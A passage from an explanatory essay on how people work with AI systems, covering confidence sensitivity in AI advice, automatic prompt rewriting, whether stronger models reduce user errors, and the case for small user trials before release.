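An AI can signal its confidence crudely, by saying "I don't know," or more finely, by giving each answer a degree of confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) distinguishes two ways the finer signal can be good. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 66 percent confidence are right 66 percent of the time. It is sensitive if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. An AI that is right 66 percent of the time and reports 66 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated but not sensitive, so its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to reject.

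An invented example shows the value of sensitivity. Priya gets 55 of 100 questions right on her own, and her AI gets 66. If the AI's confidence never varies, the best she can do is follow the AI every time and score 66. Suppose instead that its confidence is high on 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and low on the other 40, of which 9 are right. The AI still gets 66 right. But if Priya follows it on the first 60 and uses her own judgement on the rest, where she gets 22 right, she scores 79.

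Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched coloured dots for three seconds and said which of four colours was most common. They then saw an answer and a confidence rating from one of five simulated AIs and could change their answers. Sensitivity here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 percent means the confidence is useless.

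| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

Among the four equally accurate AIs, better confidence signals raised joint accuracy from 67 to 78 percent. The last AI was less accurate, yet people did as well with it as with the best of the others. With either of the most sensitive AIs, people scored at least 12 points above the better partner alone, a clear case of synergy. The results also fit Guo and colleagues' finding that people lose much of an AI's value by following it in the wrong cases, since a sensitive signal marks those cases.

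The experiment gave the signal an unusually good chance to work, because people learned the right answer after each of 100 rounds and could find out how far to trust the AI's confidence. Marta gets no such practice. Li and Steyvers also found that sensitivity varied widely among the older open LLMs they examined, so for now a chatbot may sound just as sure when it is wrong as when it is right. They describe ways to measure and improve sensitivity as an active area of research.

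### When the system rewrites the prompt

A provider can also try to repair the user's prompt automatically. DALL-E 3 normally has GPT-4 rewrite each prompt, and one group in Jahani and colleagues' picture-copying experiment used it that way. That group did better than people using DALL-E 2, but the rewriting erased 58 percent of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 (interval 40 to 76 percent).

Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added unnecessary details or subtly changed the meaning. Such changes may produce a more attractive picture, but these users wanted an exact copy. A rewriter designed for copying might have helped, so the result doesn't show that rewriting prompts is a bad idea in general. Rewriting does complicate attribution, because a user whose careful prompt gets a poor result has no way of knowing that the model received a different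 one.

Rewriting has a more basic limit for questions like Marta's, because the only way to get the missing fact is to ask her. A longer, better-worded request for help with a pulled muscle still doesn't mention the swelling, and it may make her mistaken diagnosis sound more certain.

### Will better models make user errors matter less?

People who would put most of the effort into the model expect user errors to matter less as models improve. Jahani and colleagues give a simple mathematical version of this argument. If users put in as much effort as is worth their while, the quality of the result is

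Q = 1 − k ÷ (θ × s)

where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and k is the cost of effort. Take k = 0.1, a skilled user with s = 1 and a less skilled one with s = 0.5. With a weak model (θ = 0.5), they reach 0.8 and 0.6. With a strong one (θ = 1), they reach 0.9 and 0.8, so the gap between them halves.

The picture experiment supports this. In the researchers' regression, the better model helped the weakest users roughly twice as much as the strongest. There is also some support from text tasks, where GPT-5.2 adopted far fewer of users' wrong medical suggestions than GPT-4o did. But about half of the gain in the picture experiment came from the new prompts that people wrote, so it also depended on the users.

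The Oxford trial is the main evidence against relying on better models, because people using the models did much worse than the models alone. In ChatBench, too, most of GPT-4o's lead over Llama disappeared once people were involved, so making a model more knowledgeable doesn't help its users by the same amount. But a model can also get better at asking good questions and admitting ignorance. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "better" means, and someone who wants models to interview their users can accept the Oxford results and still favor improving the model.

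Another objection is that people check less as errors become rarer. Lyell and colleagues warned of this with very accurate automation, and the people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment checked less once they felt understood. The effect on e × a is limited because a cannot exceed 1. Suppose people accept half of a chatbot's wrong answers. If a better model led them to stop checking altogether, a would double from 0.5 to 1. They would still act on fewer wrong answers if the model made fewer than half as many errors, but a smaller improvement would not make up for the lost checking.

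That limit applies if people keep asking the same questions and the remaining errors are no more harmful than the old ones. If people skip the doctor because the model has a good record, the total harm could rise even as errors become rarer. The calculation also requires the error rate in real conversations. A provider that measures e with complete exam questions will miss every error that begins with a message like Marta's.

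The best argument for testing with real users before release is that several of the remedies above would have looked like successes without it. Schröppel's readers preferred the format that didn't help them, the what-if question seemed more helpful than the one that worked better, and automatic rewriting was already part of a commercial product. Simulated patients failed to predict the Oxford results, so LLMs can't yet safely replace real users in these tests.

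Useful tests can be small, although the usual objection to trials is that they are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues paid their 180 participants £3 each plus a small bonus, or about £540 before bonuses. Everett and colleagues offered $100 to doctors in training and $199 to senior ones, about $10,000 for all 70. Staff time would add a good deal to both figures, but they are small sums for a company that sells a chatbot to millions of people. A model may still be out of date before the results appear, and the Oxford trial illustrates the delay.

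However, small trials are unlikely to find rare failures. If a provider watches 300 conversations and sees no dangerous advice, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 100. A test of that size would probably reveal that people leave out important symptoms and that the model doesn't ask about them. It could easily miss a mistake that occurs once in ten thousand conversations. The provider would then have to find that mistake after release, and most users don't complain.
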